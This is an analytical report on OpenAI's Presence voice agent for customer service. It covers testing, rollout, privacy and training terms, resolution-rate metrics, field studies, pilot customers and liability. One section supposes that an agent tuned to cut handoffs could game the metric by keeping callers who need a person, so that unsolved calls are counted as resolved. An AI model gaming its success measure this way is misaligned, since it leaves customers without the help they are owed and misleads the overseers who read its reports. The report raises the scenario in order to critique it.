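The effect can be large. In Yano and colleagues' Japanese retail tests, a model reviewed GLM-5.2's failures and attributed more than half of them to the simulated customer. A 93% pass rate in simulation is therefore a weak predictor of performance on the phone. Comparing two versions is more reliable because both face the same simulated customers, but the result can still be wrong. For example, an update that works only when customers state their dates clearly will look better in simulation than it is.

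Real conversations can fill part of the gap. According to OpenAI, Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, tests new models on transcripts of past support conversations before trying them with live customers. In one of Intercom's comparisons, a result counted as complete only if the model succeeded in all five runs. OpenAI's page calls this measure pass@k, but that term normally means at least one success in k runs, and the term for success in all k runs is pass^k.

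If the updated agent asks a different question from the one in the transcript, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits because it answers the original agent's question. A simulated customer then has to take over.

### Approval, staged rollout and rollback

OpenAI says on its product page that a human must approve every change to a Presence agent. It doesn't specify who, or whether the person who edits an update may also approve it. For the refund policy, the broadband company would sensibly want approval from both the billing department, which knows what the rule means, and whoever runs the agent.

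OpenAI's help article lists "controlled rollout, monitoring, and rollback processes" among the controls a deployment can include. In a staged rollout, only some customers get the new version at first. The company might start with 5% of annual-plan calls and have staff read every session, then move to half of the calls, and then to all of them. OpenAI doesn't publish the stages it uses or the results that would stop a rollout.

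#### How many calls a comparison takes

Suppose the live version resolves 75% of all billing calls and the company hopes the update will resolve 78%. With few calls, chance alone can produce a three-point difference. The company accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point difference (80% power). The standard formula for the number of sessions per version is:

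n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.03² ≈ 3,100

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the results vary from call to call. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a one-point difference instead of a three-point one takes about nine times as many sessions. Detecting a 15-point difference, the size of the fall in handoffs that OpenAI reports for its own phone line, takes fewer than 200 sessions per version.

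At 10,000 billing calls a month, the company could collect 3,100 sessions for each version in about 19 days by splitting the calls evenly. If it cautiously gives the update only 10% of calls, the same test takes about seven weeks. Checking the results daily and stopping as soon as the update is ahead would save time but raise the risk of a false alarm well above 5%.

The company can finish the test much faster by counting only the calls that the update is meant to change. Annual plans account for 5% of its billing calls. If the update raises the agent's resolution rate on those calls from 40% to 70%, the overall rate rises by only 1.5 points, and detecting that takes about 12,800 sessions per version. Detecting the 30-point difference among annual-plan calls takes only about 40 of those calls per version, which the company can collect in five days if it splits calls evenly between the two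 versions.

Forty calls are enough to show that the agent resolves more calls, but too few to measure rare mistakes. If none of the 40 ends in a wrong refund, the true rate of wrong refunds could still be 7%. The resolution rate can't reveal wrong refunds, because an agent that gives refunds for part months will resolve more calls than one that refuses. The company should therefore check every refund in the trial against the bill, which a program can do.

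#### Going back

A rollback restores an earlier version of the agent. It is the right response to most faulty updates, and the company should decide in advance what triggers one, such as two wrong refunds in a day.

Rolling back the agent is awkward here because the company's refund policy has changed too. If the company restores the August version, the agent will tell customers they get nothing after 30 days, which is no longer true. A safer fallback is to keep the other instructions and send every annual-plan cancellation to staff. A rollback also can't recover money already paid or correct what the agent told customers, so staff need the session logs to find everyone who spoke to the faulty version.

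### The people in the session logs

The session logs that Codex uses to find a missing refund rule also contain customers' private information. Ruiz's log would include her phone number, her payments and anything else she mentioned. A customer explaining why she cancelled may say that she lost her job or went into hospital. The schedule to OpenAI's standard data processing addendum, the part of its business terms that covers personal data, states that no sensitive data "is intended to be transferred" unless a user unexpectedly includes it.

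Presence also serves a company's own staff. An employee who asks an HR agent about parental leave may not have told their manager yet, so it matters who can open the log, even if the data never leaves the company.

OpenAI leaves logging, masking, storage and retention to each contract. Codex can find a fault in the refund policy without Ruiz's name or card number, but if the software also masks dates and amounts, Codex can't detect that the agent counted five months instead of four. If staff turn a real call into a test case, deleting the original log after 90 days doesn't remove the customer's details from the test set. Staff can avoid this by keeping the structure of the call and replacing those details with invented ones.

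Under the addendum, OpenAI is a data processor, meaning it handles personal data on behalf of the company that bought the service. That company must give people any notice the law requires and obtain any necessary consent, so in practice Ruiz's control over the log of her call depends on the broadband company telling her it exists. If she asked OpenAI to delete her call, OpenAI could redirect her to the broadband company but would not otherwise respond without that company's authorization.

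### What OpenAI may learn from a deployment

In the May 2025 version of its standard Services Agreement, OpenAI promises that it "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. Customer Content means everything that goes into the service, including input from the customer's own users, and everything that comes out. ConductAtlas' *No Use of Customer Content for Training* records the same wording in OpenAI's business terms on 9 July 2026, two weeks before Presence launched.

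The agreement defines its services broadly enough that it probably covers Presence, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this in its public terms. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI lists the ChatGPT products covered by its promise not to train on business data by default, along with the API, but doesn't list Presence. OpenAI's enterprise privacy page has a similar list, but OpenAI last updated it in January 2026, six months before the launch. The absence is more noticeable in OpenAI's *Service terms*, which have separate sections for many products but none for Presence, even though OpenAI updated them after the launch, on 13 November 2026.

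OpenAI also said at the launch that "generalized insights" from every deployment inform its research. This can be consistent with the promise, despite the apparent tension. An engineer who installs ten billing agents may learn that part months often cause trouble and build a standard test for them, without reusing anyone's conversation. Codex's work on the broadband company's own agent doesn't conflict with the promise either, if it is part of the service the company is paying for.

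Other possibilities are harder to place:

- OpenAI might count failed tool calls across all its customers. The agreement doesn't state whether such statistics are Customer Content.
- It might remove names from conversations and study the rest. The addendum has rules for de-identified data, but they apply where the customer permits or instructs OpenAI to process data in that form.
- It might learn from the updates that a customer's staff reject. The agreement lets OpenAI use "Feedback" about its services without restriction, and a rejected Codex proposal could arguably count as feedback.
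- A customer might have agreed to wider use in its order form, which overrides the standard agreement if the two conflict.

OpenAI has described its internal support agent as a system that "turns every interaction into training data", and its staff contribute datasets for fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular job). But those conversations are with OpenAI's own customers. The public material on Presence doesn't show that OpenAI trains models on other companies' calls, or that every Presence contract rules this out.

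A buyer can ask for stricter terms. A version of OpenAI's agreement for US government purchases also bars OpenAI from training any models on Customer Content without explicit agreement, except for fine-tuning and similar work done solely for that customer. It bars other uses "for commercial advantage" too. Under those terms, the broadband company could let Codex study its refund calls, but OpenAI would need explicit permission to use the same calls to improve a competitor's agent.

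## OpenAI's own phone support line

Anyone in the United States or Canada can call 1-888-GPT-0090 and ask a Presence agent about ChatGPT or another OpenAI product. Australia has its own number, and callers don't need a ChatGPT account. VKTR noted at the launch that the line was the only live Presence deployment OpenAI pointed to. It is also the only one with published results.

In the launch announcement, OpenAI makes three claims about the English-language line:

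- "Within weeks", the agent "met or exceeded benchmarks we use to grade frontline human-support quality".
- It "now resolves 75% of inbound issues without human assistance".
- The improvement process, in which Codex proposes changes, "reduced human handoffs by 15 percentage points in just 10 days". OpenAI's launch team worked on this too.

### What the figures leave out

OpenAI doesn't say how many calls the line takes, when Presence began answering them or when the 10 days were. It gives no customer satisfaction scores and no count of people who had to call again. It also doesn't define "resolved" or publish the benchmarks.

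The number of calls determines how precise the 75% figure is. The margin of error is about six percentage points either way if the figure comes from 200 calls, and about 0.6 points if it comes from 20,000. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it received millions of support requests a year, but that total includes chat and email as well as phone calls.

The claim about quality depends on where OpenAI set the benchmarks. Suppose it expects its staff to score at least 80 out of 100 on calls, and they average 92. An agent that averages 82 would meet the benchmark but be clearly worse than the staff. SiliconANGLE reported that Presence had matched the response quality of help desk representatives, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

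News coverage also misreported the 75% figure, which is the share of issues that Presence resolves on one OpenAI phone line. SiliconANGLE wrote that Presence "processes" about 75% of OpenAI's inbound support requests. This wording applies the figure to all of OpenAI's support, and an agent processes every call it answers, including the ones it can't resolve. Help Net Security's *OpenAI Presence connects AI agents to enterprise data with built-in guardrails* (2026) kept "resolves" but changed "issues" to "calls". This is a smaller error, but a caller may raise two issues and get help with only one.

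### What counts as resolved

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 customers each call the line once about one problem. The agent passes 250 calls to a person and handles the other 750 alone. Of those 750 callers, 100 give up before their problem is solved. Another 50 get an answer that turns out not to work and call back the next day. The agent therefore solves 600 problems.

A company could report any of these resolution rates for the same calls:

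| What the company counts | Calculation | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every call that ends without a person | 750 / 1,000 | 75% |
| The same, but leaving out callers who gave up | 650 / 900 | 72% |
| The same, but treating callers who gave up as failures | 650 / 1,000 | 65% |
| Only problems that stayed solved | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |

The first of these is often called containment, the share of conversations that stay with the agent, whether or not the customer's problem is solved. "Resolves" suggests something stricter, but without a definition, a buyer can't tell which row OpenAI's 75% belongs in.

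Repeat calls are especially easy to miss. If the 50 customers who called back get the same useless answer and hang up again, a company that measures containment will record 100 resolved calls even though it solved none of their problems. OpenAI may also find repeat callers hard to count because it separates conversations from the phone numbers callers used, according to its current help page, *AI phone support*. It could still count repeat calls before it removes the numbers, or recognise callers by their accounts if the agent has verified them.

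#### Fin's rate

Fin, a customer service agent from the company formerly called Intercom, has a similar figure. Earlier in 2026, Intercom put Fin's average resolution rate at 67% across more than 7,000 customer teams. By June the company was reporting about 76%, according to Digital Applied's *Salesforce Buys Fin for $3.6B* (2026). That figure is self-reported and has not been independently audited. It also averages results across many businesses and several channels, including chat, email and phone, so its closeness to OpenAI's 75% means little.

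Fin does publish more about how it counts. It divides the conversations its agent resolved by those the agent was involved in, so conversations that never reach the agent don't lower the rate. In 2026 it also stopped counting conversations in which the agent was active but never had a chance to answer. Suppose Fin is active in 800 of a company's 1,000 conversations, has no chance to answer in 100 of those, and resolves 490. The old method gives 490 out of 800, or 61%, and the new one gives 490 out of 700, or 70%. Under either method, Fin resolved 49% of the company's conversations. The new method is a fair way to judge the agent's answers, but a manager deciding how many staff to hire needs the 49%. It isn't clear how much of the rise from 67% to 76%, if any, comes from the change in method.

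Intercom also lets businesses see "confirmed" and "assumed" resolutions separately. In a confirmed resolution, the customer says the answer helped. In an assumed one, the customer leaves without asking for more help. That assumption can be wrong. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's community forum, an Intercom customer describes checking four weeks of tickets by hand. Fin had been involved in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40%. The customer judged that nine of those 16 weren't solved, which would lower the rate to 17.5%. In some cases, the system credited Fin even though a staff member had replied after it. Forty tickets from one unhappy customer can't show how common the problem is, but any buyer could repeat the check in an afternoon.

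The choice of model may affect the resolution rate less than the method of counting does. Digital Applied reports that in Fin's own tests, Fin's Apex model resolved 73.1% of conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. The best and worst models were 3.5 points apart, while changing the definition moves the rate by 15 points in the invented phone line above.

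### The fall in handoffs

The effect of a 15-point fall in the handoff rate depends on the starting rate. If the line took 1,000 calls both before and after the change, a fall from 40% to 25% would cut the calls reaching staff from 400 to 250, or by more than a third. A fall from 90% to 75% would cut them from 900 to 750, or by a sixth.

The agent keeps 150 more calls in both cases, but the improvement is probably harder to make when it starts out passing on 40% of its calls than when it starts at 90%. At 90%, the agent is barely working, and one missing connection, such as access to invoices, might explain most of the failures. At 40%, someone has probably already fixed the easy problems.

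The 75% resolution rate is weak evidence for the lower starting point. If every unresolved issue went to a person and the 10 days came just before the launch, handoffs fell from 40% to 25%. OpenAI has not confirmed either condition. The 10 days could instead have come soon after the line opened, when large improvements are easiest.

OpenAI also doesn't say what else changed during those days. For example, if a billing fault sent hundreds of callers to staff in the first week, handoffs would have fallen once engineers fixed it, regardless of what Codex proposed. Running the old and new versions side by side would rule that out, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did so.

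A business customer may also find the result hard to repeat. OpenAI's launch team helped to produce it, while an ordinary company may have only a couple of support managers with little time for the same work. OpenAI also tells callers that it may train its models on recordings and transcripts of their calls. Under its standard business terms, it can't train on business customers' content unless they agree, so OpenAI's line could improve in ways that a customer's line would not.

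### Whether callers can reach a person

It isn't clear whether the line can now transfer calls to a person. OpenAI's current help page says the phone agent cannot connect callers to a live agent, submit a report, start an escalation or account review, or guarantee a follow-up. The agent answers routine questions and directs callers with other problems to a web form or an online chat. A caller with a hacked account, for example, has to open the chat on OpenAI's help site. According to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*, that chat also starts with a virtual assistant, and a person may join if the assistant can't resolve the issue.

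In July, OpenAI described a more capable line that verified callers, used their account details and took approved actions. The company may have removed live transfers since then, or it may have written the help page cautiously so that nobody relies on the agent to file an urgent report. It may instead count a call as a handoff whenever the agent sends the caller to a different support channel.

The answer affects what the 75% means. Suppose the agent tells the caller with the hacked account to open a chat, and an employee then spends half an hour restoring the account. If OpenAI counts that call as a handoff, its resolution rate is reasonably strict. If it counts the call as resolved because the agent gave the right directions, the rate includes problems that staff still had to fix. And if the July line couldn't transfer anyone, the phrase "without human assistance" adds no information, because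 every call on the line ended that way.

The 75% figure is also a weak guide for other businesses. According to the help page, OpenAI's phone agent handles product questions, account support and general troubleshooting, while fraud, privacy requests, legal requests and copyright disputes go elsewhere. An agent that guides an insurer's customers through claims would get much harder calls.

#### Earlier accounts and outside tests

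OpenAI doesn't say whether the 75% is an improvement on what came before, and its September 2025 account of its support operation doesn't give a resolution rate for any channel. According to that account, the company began with a simple question-answering system and expanded it to handle refunds, invoices and incident lookups. The account already listed the phone among OpenAI's support channels, so Presence may have replaced an earlier voice agent.

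Glen Worthington, OpenAI's head of user operations, says in the same account that support is about "whether people get what they need". That is a better standard than whether a human agent joined the call. To measure it, OpenAI would have to ask callers afterwards or check whether they contacted support again.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a test of the phone line. The closest available account is Albumentations (2026), a complaint about OpenAI's written support on the website of an open-source image-processing library. It describes a developer who was offered six free months of ChatGPT Pro in April and found that the activation button didn't work. The developer spent about a day trying to reach a person through every available channel, then received an email signed "Mayumi, OpenAI Support". After four rounds of replies, the developer suspected that an AI agent was writing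 them. This happened three months before Presence launched and on a different channel, so it is not evidence about the phone line's accuracy.

Researchers could test the agent properly with little effort. They could call with 200 questions whose answers they already know, then record how often the agent answers correctly and how often it sends the caller to the right place.

### The risk in rewarding fewer handoffs

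An agent can reduce handoffs by solving more problems, or by failing to transfer callers who should go to a person. Suppose OpenAI is still charging a caller who cancelled her subscription in May. The agent can't see why, so it explains how to cancel. She says she has already done that, and the agent explains it again. After eight minutes she hangs up. If the company measures resolution by containment, the share of calls that end without a handoff, it will count her call as resolved.

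If Codex looks for updates that lower the handoff rate, and staff approve the ones that do, some of the approved updates will lower it by making a person harder to reach, even if nobody intends that. A supplier whose customers pay for each completed task has a financial reason not to check closely for this.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that its graders check escalation. An update that made the agent repeat the cancellation steps would fail a simulation where the agent should transfer the caller. These checks should work well where the company has a written rule, such as "transfer any charge after a confirmed cancellation". They will work less well when the only sign that a transfer is needed is the caller's growing impatience, or when nobody thought to test the situation.

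OpenAI could largely settle whether the agent got better by publishing the share of callers needing a person who reached one. If that share held steady while handoffs fell by 15 points, the agent improved. If it dropped, for example from 95% to 80%, some of the fall in handoffs came from callers who should have reached staff and didn't.

### Field studies of AI in customer support

The strongest evidence on agents that talk directly to customers comes from Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomized trial that Alibaba ran with 647 service workers in August 2024. An AI agent handled standardized chats for 302 of the workers, who supervised it and could take over. Monitoring software also passed a chat to the worker when the request went beyond the agent's abilities or the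 customer seemed frustrated. The other 345 workers handled every chat themselves.

Only about 6% of chats were simple enough for the agent. In those chats, AI cut the average length by 16.8%, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same issue within seven days didn't measurably change.

The agent finished 35% of its 11,069 chats without a takeover. That is less than half of OpenAI's 75%, but models have improved greatly since August 2024, and the two companies may not count in the same way. The differences between types of chat are more useful. Wang and colleagues compared each type with similar chats that staff had handled from the start:

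| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Software passed on a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
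| Software passed on a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

These comparisons are less certain than the overall results because Wang and colleagues couldn't randomly assign chats to the four groups and instead matched them on 12 characteristics. The frustrated customers may have had harder problems that the matching didn't account for.

When the agent completed a chat without staff, customers came back about as often as they did after talking to staff, but rated the chat almost a full point lower. Customers can therefore dislike a service that has a good resolution rate, so the lack of satisfaction scores for OpenAI's line matters.

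The software tended to pass on frustrated customers late in the chat, after the frustration had built up. Staff then replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw these chats as lost causes. Results were better when workers stepped in earlier on their own judgement. If a company pushes its agent to hold on to callers for longer, more of them may already be frustrated when they reach staff, and these were the customers staff handled worst. This could happen even if the agent eventually passes on every case.

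Across the whole study, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, and human agents handled nearly all of those chats. The assumption that only 50 of 750 callers to the hypothetical phone line would call back is optimistic by comparison. A line for ChatGPT users may get fewer repeat contacts than Taobao, because online refunds and deliveries often take days and prompt follow-up questions. But human staff also leave many problems unresolved, so a fair test would count repeat calls for both Presence and human staff.

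The trial also found a benefit in the chats the agent couldn't handle, which a resolution rate wouldn't measure. With the agent taking some of their work, the workers switched away from these chats less often. The chats became 1.8% shorter, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher.

Taobao's customers typed, but Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on a voice system. That system reduced complaints in some cases, but when it failed to recognise what callers said, more of them asked for a person and the results got worse.

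#### Studies of AI that assists staff

Other field studies tested AI that helps a human worker, a different product from a Presence agent. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports another Alibaba trial, which covered 5,940 recently hired workers over four weeks in early 2024. About half got an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. They could send, edit or ignore the suggestion, and they used it in about 22% of chats.

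Access to the assistant made chats 1.1% shorter and raised ratings by 0.04 points. Ni and colleagues estimate that chats were 4.1% shorter and rated 0.18 points higher when workers used the assistant because they had been given access. Repeat contact within three days didn't change. Workers with low ratings before the trial gained most, while the top fifth received worse ratings and more repeat contacts. Those top workers spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant, which may have interrupted work they already did well.

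The best-known study of this kind is *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). They followed 5,172 support agents as a software company introduced an AI assistant in stages, and found that issues resolved per hour rose by 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained most here too. Ni and colleagues point out that the share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction changed little on average.

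None of these studies supports the claim that an agent can replace the worker, because a person wrote or approved every message. In both Alibaba trials, AI made service faster without reducing the number of customers who came back, which is relevant to OpenAI's line.

#### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has a longer record with an agent built on OpenAI's models, though not from a controlled trial. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. That share counts all the chats the assistant handled, whether or not it resolved them. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with staff, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. OpenAI leaves out these volume, satisfaction and repeat-contact results.

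In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna's first-month figures did not show the drop in quality, and two of OpenAI's three claims cover even shorter periods, one of a few weeks and one of 10 days.

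## BBVA, SoftBank and IAG: three companies trying Presence

OpenAI named three outside companies when it launched Presence. The Spanish bank BBVA was "exploring" voice support for everyday banking in Mexico. The phone company SoftBank was "testing" customer conversations in Japanese, and the insurer IAG was "exploring" support for Australians during severe weather. None of the three appears to have announced a live Presence service by early December 2026, and none has published results.

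OpenAI put these descriptions under the heading "Proven in leading enterprises". OpenAI says it built Presence through years of deploying agents with customers, so the methods may have been heavily used before the product had a name, which would partly justify the heading. But the announcement doesn't name those earlier customers or give any results from them, so the only proof it offers buyers is OpenAI's own phone line. The three companies' trials show that large, regulated businesses are interested enough to spend time testing Presence.

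### BBVA: checking who is calling

BBVA calls itself a "design partner" for Presence, which usually means a customer that helps a supplier shape a product while it is still changing. OpenAI doesn't list the "everyday banking needs" the agent would handle, and tasks such as blocking a lost card, reading out a balance and sending money carry very different risks.

BBVA's Mexican customers already talk to an AI when they phone the bank. El Cronista reports that BBVA replaced its keypad menu with Blue, an assistant that asks callers what they need and directs them to the right service in about 30 seconds. The app identifies customers who start the call from it. Other callers give their date of birth and the last two digits of their PIN, and the bank also checks the number they are calling from.

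The second route is much weaker. Suppose a fraudster has leaked birth dates and can make calls appear to come from the customers' own numbers. Two random digits have only 100 combinations, so one guess on each of 1,000 accounts would get into about 10 of them. Locking an account after three wrong guesses wouldn't prevent this. BBVA may use further checks that El Cronista doesn't mention.

A bank can respond by letting the agent do more when the identity check is stronger. A caller who has lost their phone can't use the app and may urgently need to block a card. The agent could do that after a weak check, since blocking the wrong card is a nuisance but the bank can undo it. Before sending money to a new account, the agent should require confirmation in the app or pass the call to a person.

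Reports since the launch don't show how far the trial has progressed. Fuentes (2026), in *La IA toma el control de tus apps bancarias*, still names Blue as the assistant speeding up service in Mexico, and reports that BBVA has worked with Visa in Europe to test payments started by AI agents. Ten days later, El Economista's *Nuestro objetivo es liderar la era de la IA como lo hicimos* (2026) reported that BBVA Mexico's new chief, José Luis Elechiguerra, wants to deploy AI decisively but safely. It isn't clear whether Presence would replace Blue, run behind it or take the calls that Blue can't handle.

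BBVA knows OpenAI's products well. It gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 3,000 employees in 2024, and about 100,000 were using it by June 2026, according to a case study by OpenAI (2026). In Peru, an internal assistant cut the average time staff spent on an enquiry from about 7.5 minutes to one. The bank has also piloted OpenAI's Frontier platform. In most of this work, an employee can catch an error before it reaches a customer, which won't be true of an agent that answers the phone alone.

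### SoftBank: speaking Japanese on the phone

OpenAI gives fewer details about SoftBank's test than about the other two. It doesn't say which SoftBank brand is involved, what callers ask for or how many conversations there have been.

Understanding Japanese is probably not the main obstacle. In Yano and colleagues' typed tests, GPT-5.6 Sol followed company policies about as well in Japanese as in English, although those tests gave no credit for politeness.

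Japanese customer service requires *keigo*, honorific language in which the choice of verb depends on whose action it describes. An agent should use the respectful *goran ni naru* when the customer looks at a bill and the humble *haiken suru* when the agent itself does. An agent that swaps the two will still be understood, but it will be talking down to the customer.

Timing is harder to get right, and mistakes can cost money. Japanese listeners often say *hai*, which can mean "yes", to show they are following while the other person is still talking. Suppose a customer says it while an agent is explaining that a cheaper plan would end their free calls. If the agent takes this as consent, it will change the plan too early, but if it stops at every sound, it will keep interrupting its own explanation. It should finish explaining, ask separately whether the customer wants the change, and wait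 for the answer.

Names complicate the identity check because surnames that sound the same may be written with different characters. Watanabe, for example, has many written forms. An agent that searches for only one may miss a real customer, so it should search by pronunciation and confirm the customer's identity another way, such as with a one-time code.

#### SoftBank's other agents

SoftBank has at least two alternatives to Presence. Its subsidiary Gen-AX developed a Japanese voice agent called X-Ghost and was already providing a pilot version in July 2025 (SoftBank, 2025). Eight days before OpenAI launched Presence, SoftBank (2026) announced that it had become the exclusive Japanese partner of Sierra, which competes with Presence. The announcement doesn't make clear whether SoftBank is allowed to sell agents from Sierra's rivals.

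SoftBank reports that Sierra's agent raised the resolution rate at LINEMO, its online-only mobile brand, from 83% to 97%, and customer satisfaction from 74% to 93%. SoftBank also planned to evaluate Sierra for its SoftBank and Y!mobile brands, where a phone company would gain most from a good voice agent. Presence may therefore have to beat a supplier that already has results inside the company.

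Another Sierra agent answers about 100 enquiries a day from small businesses on SoftBank's website. Its resolution rate rose from around 50% at launch to 70%, according to Sierra's *How SoftBank's Customer Growth Division delivers fast, high-quality customer service with AI*. Sierra's software uses AI to judge whether each conversation solved the problem. Sierra's rates at SoftBank differ, at 97% and 70%, probably because the customers ask different things and perhaps because SoftBank calculates the two rates differently.

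### IAG: the week after a storm

IAG has given the most detail. Five days after the launch, it confirmed that it would use Presence to develop voice agents for its Australian business, starting with claims for natural perils such as storms and floods. IAG expected delivery to begin in the first half of its 2027 financial year, according to *IAG partners with OpenAI to explore agent-based voice solutions* (Musselwhite, 2026). Its financial year ends on 30 June (IAG, 2026), so that half ends on 31 December 2026.

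iTnews' *IAG sets hefty AI budget for next financial year* reports that in August IAG's chief executive, Nick Hawkins, described the work as still to come. The company had set aside about A$200 million for AI over the year, and more than 2,000 of its employees were already using AI in claims, fraud and service. A late start would mean a new agent taking calls during Australia's summer, when storms and cyclones are most common.

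Reports differ on which callers the agent would talk to. *IAG bets on agentic AI where conduct risk is highest* (Libatique, 2026) describes customer-facing agents that work directly on natural perils claims. iTnews' *IAG turns to OpenAI Presence for faster disaster claims response* describes agents that take simple claims unrelated to a disaster, freeing staff for complex cases. IAG could do both at different stages. The second plan is much safer, because a badly handled call would do more harm to someone who has lost their roof than to someone with a cracked windscreen.

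#### Why a surge is hard to staff

Australian insurers received 264,000 claims from extreme weather in 2025, half of them from Ex-Tropical Cyclone Alfred. Libatique puts the insured losses from Alfred at more than A$1.5 billion, or over A$11,000 per claim.

If one insurer gets a fifth of those 132,000 claims and half of its claimants phone in the first week, it receives 13,200 calls. At 20 minutes each, they take 4,400 hours, a full week's work for about 147 people who each spend 30 hours on the phone. The insurer can't keep that many people on staff just in case of a cyclone, and training them takes longer than the surge lasts, but software can answer all the calls at once.

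If the agent handled 75% of the calls alone, as OpenAI reports for its own line, the other 3,300 would still need about 37 staff, and probably more for storm claims. Most claims should also go to a person before the insurer pays anything, because they cost over A$11,000 each.

A distressed caller may mention the lost photographs first and the exposed wiring ten minutes later. An agent that works through a claim form in order will ask about safety too late, so it should start by asking whether everyone is safe and has somewhere to sleep, and pass urgent cases on immediately. Wang and colleagues found that frustrated Taobao customers stayed unhappy even after a person took over from the agent, and a long wait for that person would make the problem worse.

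IAG also has few chances to learn from live calls about cyclones. Billing calls arrive every day, which suits a staged rollout, but cyclone calls may surge for a week and then not recur for years. IAG would have to rely more on simulations, despite their weaknesses.

### Two of the three are investors

On 11 May 2026, ten weeks before the Presence launch, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, a majority-owned business whose engineers install AI systems for customers. BBVA and SoftBank Corp. are among its founding partners. Cleary Gottlieb, BBVA's law firm, confirms in *BBVA's Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026) that the bank invested, but gives no amount. OpenAI doesn't mention either investment in its Presence launch announcement.

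SoftBank's ties to OpenAI go further. Its parent, SoftBank Group, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and agreed in February 2025 to pay US$3 billion a year to use OpenAI's products across the group, according to SoftBank Group's *OpenAIおよびソフトバンクグループが提携し、企業用最先端AIを開発・販売することに合意* (2025). The two sides also have a joint venture that sells AI to Japanese companies. OpenAI owns half of it, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Launches New Joint Venture with OpenAI* (2025).

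Both companies therefore gain if more businesses buy agents from OpenAI, and letting OpenAI name them at a launch helps with that. Their inclusion on the list should count for less with a buyer than that of a customer with no stake.

Investors can also be demanding early users. They can reach senior people at OpenAI, and they have reason to find faults before other customers do. BBVA would probably lose more from a voice agent that let fraudsters into Mexican accounts than it could earn from a minority stake in an installation business. SoftBank's deal with Sierra is better evidence of independence, because SoftBank backed a competitor despite its large investment in OpenAI.

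The companies' later decisions about Presence will be more informative than their names on its launch page. If BBVA moves its callers from Blue to Presence, it will be risking its own service on the product. OpenAI doesn't name IAG among the Deployment Company's investors, so if IAG keeps the agent after its first storm season, its endorsement would be the least likely of the three to reflect a financial interest.

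### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He paid full fare and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

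Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on it. It saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the website against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

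The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, but its reasoning is ordinary and would be easy to apply to a voice agent. Suppose an insurer's agent tells a caller that her policy covers her flooded kitchen, so she pays a builder A$9,000. The policy covers storm damage but excludes river flooding, which caused the damage. The insurer would struggle to argue that she should have checked the policy herself while her kitchen was flooded.

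She might have trouble proving what the agent told her, though. Moffatt had a screenshot, but a caller usually has no record of her own, and the session log belongs to the company. The outcome of such a case may depend on how long the company keeps its logs and whether customers can get a copy.

Whether the company can recover its loss from OpenAI depends on their contract. Software suppliers usually limit what they have to pay, and OpenAI publishes no liability terms specific to Presence. A buyer should assume it will bear the cost of a wrong answer unless its contract provides otherwise.

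### What the law requires in each country

Many callers won't realise that they are talking to an AI. *Queremos hablar con humanos, pero las empresas ya eligieron a la IA* (Fuentes, 2026) cites a report by the communications company Twilio in which 90% of consumers couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. Seven in ten people trust a human more when a problem comes up, so knowing that they were talking to an AI would affect what many callers do next.

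Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. That would matter if BBVA brought a Presence agent to Spain. Mexico, Japan and Australia had no general rule of this kind at the start of 2026, but some businesses there disclose their use of AI anyway. *This broker's AI answers the phone* (Wood, 2026) describes an Australian insurance broker whose answering service tells every caller that it is an AI.

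Other duties apply whether a person or an AI takes the call:

| Country | Rule | What it means for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Data protection law of March 2025 | Customers can object to automated processing that evaluates them without human involvement and significantly affects them, which could include a refused loan |
| Japan | Telecommunications Business Act | SoftBank must deal with customers' complaints and enquiries properly and promptly |
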